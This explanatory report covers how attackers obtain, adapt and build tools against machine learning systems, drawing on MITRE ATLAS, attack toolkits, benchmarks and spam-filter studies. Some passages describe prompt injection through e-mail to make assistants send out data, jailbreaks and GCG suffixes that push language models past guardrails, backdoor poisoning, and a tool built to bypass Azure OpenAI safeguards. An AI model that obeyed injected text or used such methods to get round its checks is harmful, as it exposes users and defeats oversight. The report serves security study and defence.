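# How attackers obtain, adapt and build tools to attack machine learning systems

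## Attacks on machine learning systems and the tools they need

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition and chatbots all depend on such models, and anyone who profits from a model's mistakes has a reason to cause them. The term *machine learning system* covers the model and everything around it, which usually includes hand-written rules, blocklists, human reviewers and ordinary software. These other parts may still stop an attack that fools the model.

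Researchers have published a good deal of code that causes machine learning systems to make mistakes, and anyone can download it and adapt it to a particular target. Ordinary software, such as a file compression program, sometimes works too. Attackers may also write new tools or edit a message by hand. MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, includes all four approaches in *ATLAS* (2026), the main public catalogue of these practices.

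### What an attacker may want

The makers of an e-mail filter, for example, train it on many messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The trained filter converts each new message into numbers that represent features such as which words occur, how many links there are, and how old the sender's domain is. It combines these numbers into a score and sends the message to the junk folder if the score exceeds a threshold.

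A spammer's simplest aim is to get a message delivered, and one way to do that is to reword it until its score drops below the filter's threshold. This is *evasion*, which means getting a harmful input past a model that is already trained. The reworded message is an *adversarial example*, an input altered so that the model gets it wrong while it still serves the attacker's purpose. That last condition matters in practice because a message with its link removed might pass the filter but earn nothing. In research on images, the alteration usually has to be too slight for a person to notice. MITRE treats that requirement as optional, which suits e-mail because the spammer doesn't care whether the text looks odd so long as the recipient clicks.

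*Poisoning* happens earlier, in the data a model learns from. Many spam filters keep learning from their users' reports, so a spammer with enough accounts could mark his own messages as legitimate and wait for the next round of training. A trained model may keep the behaviour after its owner has deleted the bad data. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Poisoning doesn't always require software. For example, Twitter users taught the chatbot Tay to produce racist language using only their accounts.

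Some attackers want a copy of the filter itself. They can send it many messages, record its outputs, and train a model on the results that behaves in much the same way. MITRE calls this extraction and says attackers do it to steal intellectual property or to avoid the fee that an owner charges for each query (one input sent to the target to see how it responds). A spammer has another motive, which is to practise on the copy.

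Language models add another kind of target. Suppose the mail service includes an assistant that summarises messages and drafts replies. The assistant's model receives its instructions and the incoming mail as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between them, so a sentence in a stranger's e-mail can work as a command. This is called *prompt injection*. The attacker can try to make the assistant take an action, such as sending out the user's contacts, rather than just misjudge a message. The victim does not have to open the e-mail, either. Researchers at the security company Zenity found that Microsoft's Copilot indexed every e-mail that arrived in an inbox, read or unread. The basic tool is written text, as it is for a related attack, the jailbreak, which uses similar wording to get a model past its *guardrails*, the checks meant to stop it from taking in or producing forbidden content.

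### What the attacker can see

Which tools are usable depends largely on how much of the model the attacker can observe. A toy filter makes the differences easy to count. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't, and let the filter compute

s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each weight wᵢ measures how strongly a word suggests spam and b is a constant. The filter blocks the message when s(x) is greater than a threshold t. The attacker is looking for a version x′ with s(x′) ≤ t that still sells the product.

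*White-box access* means knowing the model's internals: its architecture, its parameters (here b and the weights) and the categories it can output. Against the toy filter, the attacker reads the weights and replaces the words that raise the score most. A neural network has no single fixed weight for each word, but its gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂s/∂xᵢ, shows how small changes to a given message would affect the score. Attack software computes the gradient, changes the input in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. Research toolkits such as CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox automate this process. White-box access is often limited to insiders, but developers also ship models inside phone apps, and researchers have extracted working model files from apps in Google's store.

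With *black-box access* the attacker sees only the model's answers, so how much they can learn depends on what an answer contains. If it includes the score, an empty message reveals b, and a one-word message then reveals that word's weight. For a vocabulary of 5,000 words, 5,001 queries therefore recover the whole toy filter. A real filter is more complex, so each comparison of scores gives only a local estimate of the gradient, and the attacker has to keep making new comparisons as the message changes. Software for these attacks either estimates gradients from differences in score or evolves an input by generating variants and keeping the best. It needs only a way to submit inputs and read the scores.

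Often the attacker sees only a label, inbox or junk, and no score. A spammer can usually get labels by opening an account with the mail provider and sending himself messages. Labels give much less information than scores. Suppose a series of 1,000 small edits turns a blocked message into a harmless one that gets through. A binary search along that series will find an edit at which the verdict flips in about ten queries. This reveals only one edit on one path, whereas ten queries with scores would have given the weights of nine words. Some algorithms can search along the boundary between the two verdicts using labels alone, but they tend to need many queries, and trial and error by hand is a serious alternative.

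MITRE puts both kinds of black-box search in one entry and describes them as generally less effective than white-box methods and as requiring more queries. Querying also risks detection, because the owner may be watching the traffic. *Generic tools*, meaning software not made for attacking models, are less affected by these limits. For example, a program that turns text into a picture of text works the same way whether or not its user knows anything about the filter.

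### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who can't inspect the target model's internals can study a similar model instead. This substitute is called a *surrogate model*, or a proxy model in MITRE's terminology. The attacker can train a surrogate on the kind of data the target's makers probably used, train it on the target's own outputs, as in extraction, or download a ready-made model for the same task.

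The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate, so he can use the gradient methods again. He alters the spam message until the surrogate classifies it as harmless, then sends the result to the real filter. If the real filter also classifies it as harmless, the attack has *transferred*. Transfer isn't guaranteed, but it can be expected some of the time because two filters that learned from similar mail tend to rely on similar cues, and a change that hides those cues from one may hide them from the other. According to MITRE, success depends on the surrogates being close enough to the target, and an attacker can use several at once. A message that fools five dissimilar surrogates is more likely to exploit a weakness they share with the target than a quirk of any one of them.

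Attackers like to practice on a surrogate model because they can do it offline, where the defender can't observe them. The real filter may receive only a handful of test messages before the attack. Training a surrogate on the target's answers requires querying the target, but once it is trained, the attacker can rehearse without limit. Researchers did this with Proofpoint's e-mail filter, which had been leaving its scores in message headers. They trained a copy on those scores and used it to compose e-mails that the real product rated well.

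A surrogate normally imitates the model but not the system around it, which may include a blocklist or an administrator who might get suspicious. In one ATLAS case, phishing pages with doctored logos got past the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the same detection system caught them.

### How MITRE ATLAS divides the subject

MITRE modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional hacking methods. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a MITRE unit that works with industry, says ATLAS draws on both real-world attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, people with permission to attack a system to test it. The July 2026 data lists techniques under 16 tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and includes 68 case studies. MITRE classes a case as an *incident* if the attacker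 had real malicious intent and as an *exercise* if researchers or authorised testers carried out the attack.

ATLAS lists acquiring tools under a tactic called Resource Development, and lists using them to train surrogate models or craft adversarial examples under a separate tactic, AI Attack Staging. Two Resource Development techniques are most relevant to where attackers get their tools.

"Obtain Capabilities" covers tools that already exist. Its sub-entries are generic software, published implementations of attacks on AI, and generative AI, which an attacker might use to make deepfakes or write malicious commands. "Develop Capabilities" covers what the attacker builds, including things that contain no machine learning, such as a website with hostile text on it. It has a sub-entry for adversarial attacks the attacker develops, whether custom-built for one victim or based on a research paper.

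Obtaining a tool and developing one can overlap. According to MITRE, someone who obtains a tool may modify it for a particular target, and someone who develops an attack may start from an existing library. A spammer who downloads a toolkit and rewrites a third of it could fit either category.

Each technique also carries a maturity label. These are the ones that bear on tools, in MITRE's data for July 2026:

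| What the attacker does | ATLAS entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gets published attack code | Adversarial AI Attack Implementations | Realized |
| Gets generic software | Software Tools | Realized |
| Gets a generative model | Generative AI | Realized |
| Builds tools of any kind | Develop Capabilities | Realized |
| Builds an adversarial attack | Adversarial AI Attacks | Demonstrated |
| Alters inputs by hand | Manual Modification | Realized |
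| Optimises inputs with full access | White-Box Optimization | Demonstrated |
| Optimises inputs through queries | Black-Box Optimization | Demonstrated |
| Transfers attacks from a surrogate | Black-Box Transfer | Demonstrated |
| Copies a model through queries | Extract AI Model | Realized |
| Corrupts training data | Training Data Poisoning | Realized |

### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE introduced the labels in September 2025 to measure the evidence behind a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as *feasible* if it has worked in a research or academic setting, *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and *realized* if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. The ATLAS website now has a filter based on these labels. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with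 CTID and Industry* that the filter helps users prioritise between emerging and mature threats.

The cases behind the table's labels are too few and too unusual to show that criminals download their attacks on AI rather than invent them. PromptRiskDB's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations*, a third-party listing of ATLAS data, links two incidents and one exercise to the entry for published attack code. In one incident, the tool was a program that rewrites executable files into equivalent variants. In the other, a tax fraud that got past face recognition and cost more than $77 million according to MITRE (2023), the tool was software that animates still photographs. Neither tool is a research toolkit, but both fit the entry because MITRE's definition includes tools "not originally designed for adversarial AI attacks". The definition also lists CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox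 and Foolbox as libraries that an attacker could use in attacks, but neither incident shows anyone doing so.

All four cases in PromptRiskDB's *Adversarial AI Attacks* are exercises by security researchers, which fits the *demonstrated* label on self-made attacks. But criminals also build things to use against AI systems, and MITRE files two such cases under the broader heading, Develop Capabilities. In one, a group called Storm-2139 wrote a tool for getting past the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. In the other, a malware author embedded a prompt injection meant to mislead AI-based analysis, though it didn't work on the models that the security company Check Point tried. If MITRE had filed either case under the narrower heading, that heading would presumably be labelled *realized* too.

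A single incident is enough for the top label, so the label doesn't show how often attackers use a technique, how well it works, or whether they needed it. A lower label is only weak evidence that attackers don't use a technique. Investigators could identify the file-rewriting program because it was public, but they may have nothing to compare with code that an attacker wrote and kept private. The labels can also change quickly. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025 and more than twice as many ten months later. In the table, altering inputs by hand is *realized*, while all three ways of computing the alteration are only *demonstrated*. Despite the labels' limits, this contrast seems more informative than the one between obtaining and developing tools.

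Evidence about attackers' tools comes from very different activities, so there is little reason to expect it all to agree. Anyone can install a published toolkit and measure how well its attacks work, but this doesn't show who uses it. Laboratory researchers choose how much access to give themselves, and they often attack a bare model with no blocklist. Authorised testers attack whole products, but they are paid a salary and don't fear arrest, while competition contestants do whatever the scoring rules reward. Criminals can stop at the first cheap method that makes money, and their attacks are recorded only if somebody notices and publishes them. Trials of AI agents that write attacks address the newer question of how much skill a human attacker still needs. The results of defence tests depend on how hard the tester tried to break the defence, and surveys of defenders cover only what they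 happened to see. A technique can therefore be common in the research literature but absent from crime reports because it is impractical, because something simpler was good enough, or because nobody caught it.

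## What published attack software contains and how well it works

Most published attack code starts as a supplement to a research paper. Researchers put the program they used to test their attack on the code-hosting site GitHub so that others can repeat the experiments. Such code often runs only on the models and data in the paper. *Attack toolkits* are libraries that implement several published attacks behind one interface, so users don't have to adapt each program separately. Companies also sell or give away testing frameworks that security teams use to attack their own employers' systems.

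Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, tried to count the toolkits. They started with 11 well-known ones, searched GitHub for more, and inspected 334 candidates. They rejected 317 of these, for instance because they were course assignments, copies of other projects or loose scripts for a single paper. The remaining 17 brought the total to 28, more than three quarters of them from universities. Of the attack types in these toolkits, 89% were for evasion and few were for poisoning or copying models. The search covered only Python projects, and the 28 don't include the main tools for testing language models.

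### The main toolkits

CleverHans is the oldest of the well-known toolkits. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues from Pennsylvania State University, Google Brain and more than a dozen other institutions described it in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). One of them, Goodfellow, recommended it in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) to people who wanted to test their own models against the best known attacks.

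Foolbox, another university project, followed in 2017. Its designers thought the fairest way to compare models was to find the smallest change to an input that makes each one make a mistake. *Foolbox* (2017) presents the software as an improvement on CleverHans built around that measure.

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the widest scope. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, it covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, the last of which target the privacy of the training data. ART also includes defences, and it works with simpler models such as decision trees as well as neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) lists its intended users as researchers running large experiments and developers who want to secure their applications. IBM handed the project to the Linux Foundation in 2020.

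TextAttack, which university researchers released in 2020, attacks models that process language, such as classifiers that label a review positive or negative. It mostly changes words and characters in the input text. Users can also train models on the altered texts to make the models harder to fool.

Chatbots and other generative models need different tests, because the attacker wants a forbidden reply rather than a wrong label. NVIDIA's garak sends a model prepared prompts and checks the replies. It works with models on the user's own computer or with commercial services. *garak* (2024) describes it as a tool for security staff who don't know machine learning. By late 2025 it had 33 categories of test, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025).

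Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, a free tool for security professionals and machine learning engineers. It can use one language model to write an attack and another to judge the response, and it can carry an attack across several turns of conversation. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared PyRIT with garak, which at the time relied mainly on fixed prompts and fixed checks. Microsoft (2025) also uses PyRIT to run the AI Red Teaming Agent in its Foundry development platform.

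In the table, the attack counts for the first four toolkits come from Owotogbe and colleagues.

| Toolkit | Maker | Main targets | Attacks | Latest recorded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Penn State, Google Brain and others | Neural networks | 18 | 2023 |
| Foolbox | University researchers | Neural networks | 55 | 2024 |
| ART | IBM | Many types of model | 74 | December 2025 |
| TextAttack | University researchers | Text models | 16 | 2025 |
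| garak | NVIDIA | Language models | 33 categories | February 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Language models and applications | No comparable count | September 2026 |

The two language-model testers are still being updated. AppSec Santa, a software review site, dates a garak release to February 2026, and Rubinlake's *PyRIT* page lists PyRIT releases in July and September 2026. The older toolkits are less well maintained. Owotogbe and colleagues classed a project as active if anyone had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five of the 28 were active, including ART. CleverHans, Foolbox and TextAttack were not, although CleverHans had more stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) than any other toolkit in the study. The median project became inactive after about 3.4 years.

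ART may since have become inactive too. In June 2026, OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* page listed its last change as 12 December 2025, 180 days earlier. But an inactive toolkit can still run, and old versions usually stay online. ART's developers removed support for two ageing machine learning frameworks in version 1.20.0, along with the attacks that existed only for them (NewReleases, *ART 1.20.0*). The previous version still accounted for about 6% of ART downloads in the spring of 2026. New toolkits also keep appearing. For example, Talluri (2026), an independent researcher, released one with more than 50 attacks, described in *AUTO-ART*.

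### The parts of a toolkit

A spammer who wants to use a toolkit against a mail provider's filter first needs a wrapper, which is code that submits inputs to the target and converts its answers into a standard form. Toolkits come with wrappers for models in common frameworks such as PyTorch, but they are unlikely to have one for his provider. He would have to write code that sends test messages to his own account and reports where they land.

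The attacker also has to set a goal. Against a classifier, the goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. For a model that produces text, *TextAttack* (2020) offers goals such as an output that shares no words with the original.

Attack toolkits limit changes to an input so that the altered version stays useful. Image toolkits usually cap the size of the change to the pixels. In TextAttack, a separate component called the transformation proposes changes, for example by listing synonyms, and the limits then remove the unacceptable ones. These limits can require that a replacement word be the same part of speech, that the sentence pass a grammar check, or that a second model rate the new sentence as close in meaning to the old one.

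The search method selects which of the remaining changes to try next, and the success test determines when to stop. The test is simple for a spam filter, where it only has to check whether the message reached the inbox. It is much harder for a chatbot, because it requires judging whether a reply really contains forbidden content. Garak has the same parts under other names. Its "generators" connect to the target, "probes" supply the prompts, "buffs" modify them, and "detectors" test for success using keywords or trained classifiers.

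A user attacking a new target of a familiar type may need to rewrite only the wrapper. A new type of input also needs new transformations and limits. A cap on pixel changes is meaningless for an e-mail or a computer program, for example, and a program must still work after it is changed. Search methods carry over more easily because they can work from the numbers or labels that the target returns.

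In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks on language models in one framework. On average, 82.5% of the code behind each attack was shared, and the rest was specific to that attack. This is a rough guide to how much code is reusable, since it compares different attacks rather than different targets. It suggests that most of the code in an attack program handles routine work such as formatting messages, storing results and keeping logs.

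### How the software searches

Gradient methods need white-box access, either to the target or to a surrogate. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, which changes the input in a single step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input as a list of numbers. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one, and ∇L is its gradient. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with its sign, +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

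Take a filter with two features, each between 0 and 1. The first, x₁, measures how much sales language a message contains, and x₂ measures how well established the sender looks. The filter computes

s = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1

and blocks the message if s is above 0. A spam message with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 2.4 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the filter blocks it.

The filter converts s into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is about 0.65 here. The usual loss for a spam message is L = −ln p. Its gradient is −(1 − p) × (4, −2), or roughly (−1.42, 0.71), with signs (−1, +1), so the attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second. With ε = 0.15, the features become 0.45 and 0.55, the new score is 1.8 − 1.1 − 1 = −0.3, and the message gets through.

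The score fell by 0.15 × (4 + 2) = 0.9, which is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. This helps explain why images are easy targets. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the direction of one big step may soon stop helping. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. It recomputes the gradient at each step and moves the input back to the nearest permitted point if the step has exceeded the limits. Some gradient attacks fix ε in advance and search for the worst error within it, while others search for the smallest change that causes an error. In the example, any ε above 0.1 would have been enough to cause one.

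Score-based search doesn't need access to the model's gradient. Against a text model, the software may remove each word in turn, record how far the score drops, and then replace the words that mattered most. Ranking the words in a 200-word message takes about 200 queries, before any are replaced. TextAttack can also keep several promising versions and change each one further, or combine parts of successful versions in a genetic algorithm. Against images, one common method makes random changes and keeps those that help. Another estimates the gradient by comparing scores. *Evasion*, documentation from the security vendor Dreadnode, calls this method "powerful but query-hungry" for inputs with many features. A full estimate for the small image above would take more than 3,000 queries.

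If the target returns only labels, the software can start with an input that the target already gets wrong, perhaps a heavily distorted version of the original. It moves this input towards the original until the label is about to flip, then tries small random changes around that point. The changes that keep the wrong label show roughly which way the boundary between the two labels runs, so the software can move along it to a point closer to the original. This method is slow, but its advantage over gradient methods is that, as Dreadnode notes, a defence that only hides or scrambles gradients won't stop it.

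### Different versions of the same attack

A toolkit's version of an attack may work badly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested this for gradient attacks on image classifiers. It took 20 attacks from six libraries, including CleverHans, Foolbox and ART, and from the inventors' own code where available. This gave 102 implementations, counting each way of measuring the size of a change to an image separately. It ran them against nine models, some undefended and some trained to resist attack. Five of the models classified small images from CIFAR-10, and four classified larger photographs from ImageNet.

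Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. A forward pass produces the model's answer and a backward pass produces a gradient, so an attack that uses one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. With few exceptions, the researchers kept the default settings. Their software counted the passes and, once an attack reached the limit, returned correct answers and zero gradients so that the attack could make no further progress.

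Nearly all of these attacks succeed if they can change the image as much as they like, so the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim, doesn't separate good versions from bad ones. Cinà and colleagues looked at how small the changes were. For each attack they plotted the share of images that the model still classified correctly against the size of change allowed. A better attack makes this curve fall sooner and leaves less area under it. They also drew a reference curve from the smallest change that any attack had found for each image. The score is

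(B − A) / (B − A*)

where A is the area under the attack's curve, A* is the area under the reference curve, and B is the area if the attack never succeeded. If B is 10, A* is 2 and A is 4, the score is 6/8, or 75%. An attack scores 100% only if it matches the best known result on every image.

APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, produced some of the widest gaps:

| Images | Measure of change | Better version | Weaker version |
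|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sum of all changes | Inventors' code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest single change | Inventors' code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet | Straight-line distance | AdvLib, 95.9% | Inventors' code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet | Largest single change | AdvLib, 97% | Inventors' code, 39.1% |

The gap in the first row came largely from one default setting. ART started the attack from five random points while the inventors' code used one, so ART's version used up its budget before trying to find smaller changes. With a larger budget it would presumably have done better. Even within the budget, it fooled the models on 98.8% of the images when the size of the change didn't matter, so an attacker who doesn't mind visible changes might never notice the problem.

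On ImageNet, the weak version was the inventors' code, which used a different loss function from the version in AdvLib. AdvLib is a smaller library whose versions often ranked near the top. Foolbox had several of the best implementations and some of the worst, including one that succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on how much it could change them. It would therefore be a mistake to pick one library and trust every implementation in it.

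### Attacks that fail silently

Some faults in attack code are easy to spot. Cinà and colleagues found that three attacks, from Foolbox, Torchattacks and one inventor's repository, crashed under certain conditions. Faulty code is more misleading when it finishes normally and reports that the model resisted the attack.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found a fault in the PGD code of four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The code returned the last input it had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model and later steps had undone that success. Keeping the best input found so far fixes this. AttackBench's software did so for every attack, so its scores don't penalise the fault, and someone using the libraries directly could get worse results.

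Pintor and colleagues described five other ways for a gradient attack to fail. The gradient may be missing or zero, or it may be too noisy to be useful. The search may stop too early or get stuck in a flat region. The attacker may have prepared the input on a surrogate model that leaves out part of the defence.

The researchers then repeated the original tests of several published defences, using 100 inputs for each. Defensive distillation had appeared to keep a model 95% accurate under attack, but only because it pushed the model's outputs to such extremes that the computer couldn't calculate a useful gradient. When the researchers took the gradient from an earlier stage of the calculation, accuracy fell to 1%. Another defence had kept accuracy at 48% only because its original test ran PGD for just 10 steps. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero. A third defence's accuracy fell from 67%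 to 9% after several corrections to its test. In the original version, the attack had found a working input and then discarded it in 23% of cases. The researchers chose defences whose tests were already known to be wrong, so these figures show how large such errors can be but not how common they are.

These faults matter more to a defender than to an attacker. A company may deploy a weak model because it saw an attack fail, while an attacker loses some time and can try another tool. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on ready-made attack code without checking it.

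### The same problems with language models

Software for attacking language models has similar faults. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit from the Technical University of Munich, corrects several of them. One affects GCG, which uses gradients to build a string of odd-looking text. Adding this string to a forbidden request makes the model more likely to comply.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GCG searches over tokens directly. Some of the sequences it finds are impossible to type, because the program that splits text into tokens would divide the same characters differently. Earlier tools checked only the added string and missed problems where it met the surrounding text. In 3,000 runs, the Munich team's stricter check caught 2% more impossible sequences than earlier tools did, and these appeared in 94% of the runs. With the attack and model unchanged,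 this check and other corrections to the handling of tokens raised the success rate by up to 28% on some models.

Unequal compute budgets also distort comparisons between attacks. Researchers usually run GCG with default settings that use many steps, so it seems to need more compute than newer attacks. But *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) shows that GCG can reach substantial success rates with far fewer steps.

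Published success rates also depend on what counts as success. One test might count any reply that isn't a refusal, while another counts only instructions that would actually help someone do harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its developers couldn't reproduce some published rates, partly because criteria differed. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, following each original paper's criterion and settings as far as they could, and their success rates came within 5.7 percentage points of the published rates on average. Much of the disagreement between papers may therefore come from how researchers run and judge the attacks, rather than from attacks that never worked.

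### Downloads and users

Download counts don't identify a tool's users. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page counted about 27,700 downloads of ART in 30 days in mid-2026, and Rubinlake gives about 80,000 for PyRIT in the 30 days to the end of September. The ART figure includes downloads by automated systems that reinstall the package every time a developer tests code. A criminal's download would look the same as a student's, and the counts omit copies that people pass on privately. Owotogbe and colleagues caution that stars and other activity on GitHub don't measure private use either.

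The benchmarks are also a poor guide to what a criminal would choose. AttackBench scores attacks on how little they change an image when the attacker can see inside the model. A spammer can usually make large changes but can't see inside the filter, so a high-scoring attack may be useless to him and a low-scoring one may be good enough. He also has to turn the software's numerical output back into a message that people can read and respond to, which is rarely a problem with images.

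## Laboratory studies of adapting attacks to spam filters and malware detectors

A spammer has to write a message that gives the word counts he wants and still sells the product, because he can't send the counts to the filter directly. An attack toolkit made for images doesn't face this problem, since it can save its altered numbers as a picture.

Researchers call the numbers a model receives the *feature space*. The real objects they describe, such as messages, program files or network packets, make up the *problem space*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) explains why changes to the numbers are hard to reproduce in the real objects. A toolkit that works on the numbers may produce values that no real object can have, such as half an occurrence of a word in a message. Changing the real object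 to adjust one feature also tends to change others. For example, if a spammer breaks up "discount" with a space, the filter no longer counts that word, but it may count the two fragments. These unplanned changes, which elShehaby and Matrawy call side-effect features, can shift the model's output in either direction.

Programs are less forgiving than messages. A reader can cope with a misspelt word, but one misplaced byte will probably corrupt a whole program, as Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) point out in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*. They limit the attack software to alterations that are safe by design. An image attack looks for a change δ that increases the model's loss on x + δ. Demetrio and his co-authors replace the sum with a function:

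x′ = h(x; δ)

Here h makes only the permitted kinds of alteration, and δ controls which ones it makes and the size of each. For e-mail, h might insert words from a list, and δ would specify which ones. Existing search methods can then adjust δ, so most of the new work is writing h, which requires knowledge of e-mail or program files rather than machine learning.

### A toy spam filter

Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. It gives each word the weight

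w = ln(share of spam containing the word ÷ share of legitimate mail containing it)

and adds up the weights of the words in a message. It blocks the message if the total is above 2. This is a simplified version of a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the early 2000s. All the numbers here are invented.

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Weight | Weight after retraining |
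|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 20% | 1% | 3.00 | 3.51 |
| discount | 30% | 6% | 1.61 | 1.94 |
| thanks | 10% | 40% | −1.39 | −0.47 |
| attached | 5% | 25% | −1.61 | −1.79 |
| meeting | 2% | 20% | −2.30 | −0.09 |

A spam message containing "pills" and "discount" scores 3.00 + 1.61 = 4.61, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 2.31, which is still too high. Adding "thanks" as well lowers it to 0.92, and the message gets through.

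These changes reduce the spammer's sales. Suppose a delivered batch of messages earns him $20 and each added word costs him $1 in lost sales, because the text looks stranger. He could instead replace "pills" with a vaguer word that has no weight, which would lower the score to 1.61 but cost him $8, because fewer readers would understand what he is selling. He therefore adds the two words and keeps $18. If he needed more than 20 words, he would lose money by sending the batch.

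Suppose users then report 200 copies of the altered message, and the owner retrains the filter on all 1,200 spam messages. "Meeting" now occurs in 220 of them, or about 18%, almost as often as in legitimate mail, so its weight shrinks to nearly zero. The altered message scores 3.51 + 1.94 − 0.47 − 0.09 = 4.89, higher than the original message scored before the attack. The spammer needs new words, though "attached" has become slightly more useful to him because a smaller share of spam now contains it.

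Retraining also has a downside for the filter's owner, because it can raise the spam scores of some legitimate messages. A legitimate message with the words "discount" and "meeting" scored −0.69 before retraining and now scores 1.85, just below the spam threshold.

### The first spam experiments

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) introduced the idea of a spammer who weighs costs against earnings. It treated spam filtering as a game between a naive Bayes filter and a spammer who knew everything about the filter. For each blocked message, a program found the lowest-cost set of changes that would get it through, and sent the altered message only if the changes cost less than a delivery was worth. In one version the spammer could add about 20 words, in another each added letter had a cost, and in a third he could only replace words with synonyms.

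One of the researchers' two test collections had 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With no attack, the filter missed between 94 and 165 spam messages, depending on how heavily they penalised it for blocking legitimate mail. When the spammer could add words, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed more than 400.

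Dalvi and his co-authors then built a filter that checked whether a harmless-looking message could be disguised spam. When the spammer added words, it missed between 93 and 164 messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed with no attack. The test favoured the defence because the new filter was designed with knowledge of the spammer's costs and methods, while the spammer assumed he was still facing the ordinary filter.

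When the spammer and the filter played repeated rounds, the filter's results kept swinging between two levels. The spammer's good words stopped helping him once the filter had seen them in spam. He then stopped using them, so they became rare in spam and helped him again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that a real spammer doesn't have perfect knowledge of the filter. Their other 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much a spammer could do with less knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but learns them differently. Both were trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

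For a spammer with no access to the filter, adding random dictionary words backfired, because spammers were already doing this and the filters had learned to associate such words with spam. Common English words worked better, but a spammer usually needed more than a thousand of them. Words that were common in news articles or other public texts but rare in spam worked best, and as few as 112 were enough against one filter and 149 against the other. A spammer would have needed luck to do so well, though, because the best source of words for one filter was the worst for the other.

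A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed far fewer words to get spam past the filter. He first found a message that the filter only just blocked, then added one word at a time. Any word that got the message through counted as a good word. A longer procedure also compared good words with one another to find the best.

| Method | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
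|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Test for good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Test for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. But it was easier to fool by testing words against it, because it gave some words very large weights, and a spammer who found those words needed only a few of them.

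Lowd and Meek also tried retraining the filters. The lists of good words that they had found by testing had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. They then retrained each filter on a set of recent mail that included the altered spam, and gave this mail extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack, but the simulated spammer kept using the old lists. Lowd and Meek said that retraining works if the owner can do it faster than spammers can find new words.

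### Poisoning a spam filter

Retraining a filter on spam full of ordinary words can make it treat those words as signs of spam, as happened with "meeting" in the toy example. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests that showed this effect. The filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other.

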